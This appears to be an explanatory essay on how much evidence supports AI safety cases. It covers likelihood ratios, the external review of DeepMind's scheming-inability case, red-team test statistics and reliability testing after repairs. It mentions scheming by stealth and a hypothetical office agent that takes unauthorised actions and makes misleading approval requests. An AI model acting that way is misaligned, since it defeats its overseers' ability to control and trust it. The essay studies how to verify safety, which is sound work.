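For the 5 unread cases after the 35 passes, the factor is 1 ÷ 0.32, or 3.1. If the 5 cases were so alike that a patch would stop all or none of them with equal probability, the factor would be only 1 ÷ 0.65, or 1.5. A second piece of evidence therefore adds most when it would be unlikely if the claim were false, which is a reason to hold back cases that differ from one another.

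Bloomfield and Rushby show how the measure can reveal that evidence is weaker than it sounds. In software testing, an oracle is a way of judging whether each test came out right. Suppose developers thoroughly validated their oracle on the previous version of a system, and the requirements have since changed slightly. Unless the developers know more about how the oracle works, its earlier success is equally probable whether or not it judges tests correctly under the new requirements, so the evidence scores zero. The office developers may have the same problem, because a program that recognised the original agent's unauthorised actions might not recognise a misleading request for approval, which only the new agent makes.

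### Doubts about the numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby advise against putting numbers into these formulas in most cases. They think rating the probabilities as low, medium or high is enough to make a reviewer consider how the same evidence could have arisen if the claim were false.

Barrett and colleagues assigned numbers to a fragment of a safety case about whether an AI system would help people carry out cyberattacks. The fragment had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. They expect high confidence to be even harder to reach in a full safety case, which would have many more components. If one of the seven components were the claim that the office mitigation is general, with 93% confidence, confidence in the whole would be only about 89%, even with the other six at 99.3%.

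They also cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases. Thirteen had a negative opinion of numerical confidence, one had a positive opinion, and five had no opinion or an unclear one. Some doubted that anyone can reduce the qualitative information in a safety case to single numbers.

### An outside review of a real safety case

Google DeepMind has published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. According to the safety case, a model would need to be as good at stealth as the best humans to do this, and would also need basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of what it is and how people are using it. DeepMind's tests indicated that Gemini lacked these abilities. Because the argument relies on the model's inability, it involves no mitigation that developers could have fitted to recorded failures. It still raises the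 same problem of inferring behaviour in real use from behaviour on a particular set of tasks.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applied Assurance 2.0 to that safety case. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the work for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as exploratory research. Bloomfield helped originate Assurance 2.0, so the review was not an independent trial of the method.

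The reviewers graded the evidence for each claim as strong, moderate or weak confirmation, as mixed or neutral, or as disconfirmation. They found moderate confirmation that Gemini does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak confirmation that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. They gave the same grades for situational awareness, moderate for the claim about the tasks and weak for the broader claim.

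The reviewers' reasons would apply to many tests of mitigations. Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tasks followed the same pattern: the model had to realise that it could not finish without changing a configuration file. The reviewers therefore did not count the tasks as eleven separate pieces of evidence. A model might also fail these tasks because it gives up easily or handles tools badly. It might also gain awareness over many sessions, which a single-session test would miss.

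Two of the reviewers weighed the evidence. They found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but concluded that its outputs "were not directly useful" and recommended it only if time permits. The team reported no numerical scores because the probabilities were too subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disagreements were about whether the tasks measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over. A more exact formula would not have settled those disagreements. The reviewers got more from looking for counterexamples. They challenged DeepMind's assumption that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm by citing the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems without any stealth.

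They also objected to relying only on tests of the finished product, since aviation and nuclear engineering require evidence about the development process and the organisation too. Such evidence gives Maher's view a practical use, because a reviewer who trusts the way a team works has a reason, independent of any particular test results, to trust its mitigation.

### How much a clean result can show

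Where the evidence is a count of failures on fresh tests, calculation is more useful. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, works out the most that a test with no failures can do for a claim of safety. (In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.) Kaur compares an unacceptable failure rate with an acceptable one. If n independent tests produce no failure, then:

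likelihood ratio for the unacceptable rate = [(1 − unacceptable rate) ÷ (1 − acceptable rate)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the unacceptable failure rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, the likelihood ratio for a run with no failures is (0.99 ÷ 0.995)⁵²⁰, or about 0.07. This raises the odds on the acceptable rate about fourteenfold. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the odds rise by less than a third. To raise the odds tenfold, a developer would need 458 tests without a failure at the first pair of rates and about 4,600 at the second. If the unacceptable rate is one in 100,000 and the acceptable rate is half that, even 100,000 tests without a failure would not double the odds.

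In the earlier example, completing 300 office tasks without a failure gave the claim that the failure rate is below 1% a severity of 0.95. On Kaur's formula, the same result multiplies the odds of a 0.5% rate over a 1% rate by only 4.5. The two results are consistent, because an agent with a 1% failure rate would complete all 300 tasks without a failure about 5% of the time, and an agent with a 0.5% rate would do so only 22% of the time. The test is therefore good at exposing an agent that fails on 1% of tasks, but not very good at distinguishing it from one that fails half as often.

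Kaur also compares a clean result with a single observed failure, and finds that above a certain failure rate the clean result is the stronger evidence. But one failure in 520 prompts also favours a failure rate of 0.5% over 1%, because an agent with the 1% rate would be expected to fail about five times. Kaur acknowledges this, but someone who reads only the summary could conclude that the clean result outweighs unfavourable evidence.

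The formula assumes that the tests are independent. Prompts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than the same number of independent prompts. For groups of 10 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, Kaur divides the number of prompts by 1.9, which leaves AdvBench with the equivalent of about 274 independent prompts. The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries and found that the prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But the queries came mostly from ordinary users, and the prompts may be closer to what attackers write.

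Design evidence breaks the formula in another way. Kaur's more general version replaces the two failure rates with the chances that a procedure would expose a failure in an unsafe system and in a safe one. If the developers revised the mitigation until it passed these tests, both chances are close to zero. The likelihood ratio is then 1 however many tests there are, as it was for the 35 passes.

To estimate the first chance, Kaur recommends trying the procedure on a system known to have the fault. The office developers could easily do this by giving a copy of the agent the list of 35 blocked actions, which they know to be a narrow patch, and running it on the 300 new tasks. If the copy failed on 3% of them, and a general fix would fail on 0.5%, then seeing no failures with the real mitigation would favour a general fix over a patch like the list by about 2,000 to 1. If the copy passed all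 300 tasks, they couldn't be used to tell a general fix from such a patch.

### Testing software again after a repair

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have long studied how much a system's record before a repair can tell them about the repaired system. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) addresses this question and followed discussions about the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The utility wanted to show, with 99% confidence, that the software would fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000. If the assessor starts by treating every failure rate as equally probable, this requires 4,602 consecutive failure-free simulated demands.

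If a failure occurs, the engineers must remove the fault and test again. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and require another 4,602 demands without a failure. This rule ignores the failure, although it seems cautious because it gives no credit for the earlier successes. Littlewood and Wright point out that even unrepaired software would eventually pass if people kept repeating the test. The office developers' reruns had the same weakness.

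Their own rule counts all demands, including those from before the repair. After one failure, the software needs 6,635 demands in total. If the failure came on the 1,000th demand, the repaired version must handle another 5,635 without failing, which is more than the 4,602 in the original test. If it came on the last of the 4,602, the repaired version must handle 2,033 more.

The rule gives the repair no credit for having removed a fault, and it does not allow for a repair that introduces a new one. A new office agent would need 458 clean tasks to show with 99% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. Under the rule, the repaired agent would need about 4,700, because the original 40 failures in 1,000 tasks would also count. That seems too harsh if the mitigation has removed a cause that the 40 failures shared. But a developer who restarts the count from zero is assuming that it has, which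 is the point in dispute.

### When the new system is probably no worse

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that gives some credit for an expected improvement. The assessor states only a few beliefs she can defend, rather than a full set of prior probabilities, and the method finds the worst result consistent with those beliefs.

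Suppose she is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most 0.001 of demands, and 90% sure that the new system is no worse than the old one. The two doubts, of 1% and 10%, add up to at most 11%. She must therefore be at least 89% sure that both beliefs are true, in which case the new system's failure rate is also at most 0.001. In the worst case it is exactly 0.001, and in the remaining 11% the new system fails every time:

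worst expected failure rate before testing = 0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 = 0.111

Testing soon rules out a system that always fails. The worst case is then a system bad enough to matter but good enough to have survived the tests. If z is its failure rate and the new system has passed n tests:

worst expected failure rate = [0.89 × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.11 × z × (1 − z)ⁿ] ÷ [0.89 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.11 × (1 − z)ⁿ]

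The method chooses the z that makes this as large as possible.

| Tests without a failure | Most damaging value of z | Worst expected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.0051 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.00104 |
| 10,000 | 0.0011 | 0.001 |

A thousand clean tests bring the figure almost down to the old system's 0.001, but no number of tests will bring it below that. The assessor has said only that the new system is probably no worse than the old one, so the worst case must always allow for the two being equally bad. The figure can fall below 0.001 if she has some confidence that both systems are free of faults.

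With this floor, the result cannot show that the office mitigation reduces unauthorised actions below the old agent's rate of about 4%. It can help show whether the mitigation has damaged anything else, which developers often neglect to check. If the old agent hardly ever lost a file during ordinary work, and the developers have good reason to think that the approval rule does not affect this, a moderate number of clean tasks could show that the new agent is nearly as reliable.

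Littlewood and colleagues also warn that even an assessor who is *certain* that the new system is no worse than the old one should not simply use her beliefs about the old system as her prior for the new one, because this can be too optimistic. Suppose she believes there was a 50% chance that the old agent never failed and a 50% chance that it failed on 10% of tasks. If she uses these figures as her prior for the new agent, 100 tasks without a failure would make her almost sure that it never fails, with an expected failure rate of about 0.000003. But if the mitigation would have reduced a 10% failure rate to 1%, the remaining fault would be harder to detect, even though the agent would be safer. An agent with a 1% failure rate passes all 100 tasks more than a third of the time, so the expected failure rate after 100 successes would be about 0.003, a thousand times higher.

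These calculations treat tests as independent and typical of real use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) addresses the first assumption and notes related work on systems that move to a new environment, as the office agent does when it leaves the simulator. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extends the worst-case approach to the probability that software will run without failure in future. An assessor still needs tests that the developers did not use in design. She can use this work to determine how little she may conclude from those tests if her other beliefs are weak.

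### What regulators ask, and who does the checking

Some regulators have rules for a system that replaces or modifies an older one. Littlewood and colleagues mention that the US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified route for a new medical device if its maker shows it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. They also mention that French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe overall as before. Both rules compare the new system with the old, but meeting them doesn't show how much a mitigation has improved a system that was not safe enough.

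Standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much rigour a given level of risk requires. In 2025, Barrett and colleagues found no equivalent for the most advanced AI systems and knew of no standard guidelines on how developers should assess confidence in a safety case. Developers had to decide for themselves how much evidence was enough.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a research code of eight principles, including independent verification, and relates it to the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In its pilot study of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations. The sample was tiny and Navaie assessed the papers alone, but the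 contrast suggests that researchers find it much easier to admit doubts about their own evidence than to have someone else test it.

Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep held-out test sets and control access to them, so that reviewers need not take the developers' word that nobody used the test cases in design. These bodies would also need to limit how much each result reveals, as Thresholdout does.

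### Objections from developers

A developer may object that failures are too scarce to set aside. The office team has only 40, and any it keeps back cannot help it understand the problem. The number it must keep back depends on how easily a patch would pass. If a patch stops 80% of the unread failures, rather than the half assumed in the main calculation, the team needs 16 of them to learn as much as it would have from 5, which is 40% of its total. If the team has a simulator, it would do better to study all 40 and generate new cases. Running the original agent on another 400 tasks should produce about 16 new failures. Incidents from real use are harder to replace, so there the team may have to rely on cross-validation or future incidents.

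Holding cases back can also leave a known danger unexamined. If one of the 5 unread failures shows the agent sending medical records to a stranger, the designers should know about it, even if that makes the test less clean. Someone outside the design team could read every failure as it arrives, pass on the dangerous ones at once and hold back a random selection of the rest. The held-out cases would then be milder than average, so success on them would be weaker evidence that the mitigation works on the worst failures. The safety case should state this limitation.

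Developers might also object that searching for failures and testing reliability compete for the same time. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues compared tests that seek out failures with tests that imitate ordinary use, judging each by how reliable the software was after engineers had fixed every failure found. Tests that imitate use have the advantage of also estimating reliability, if they imitate that use well. A team could seek out failures while designing the mitigation, then run tests that imitate use once it has finished.

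One round of outside review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, and the reviewers recognise that companies under commercial pressure will want something quicker. They say that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case on grounds they found very early and asked for the missing information before going further. A reviewer of a mitigation could start by asking which tests the developers used in design, how many versions they tried and what a deliberately narrow patch would have scored. A company with good records could answer the first two questions in an afternoon, and the third would take one more run of the tests.
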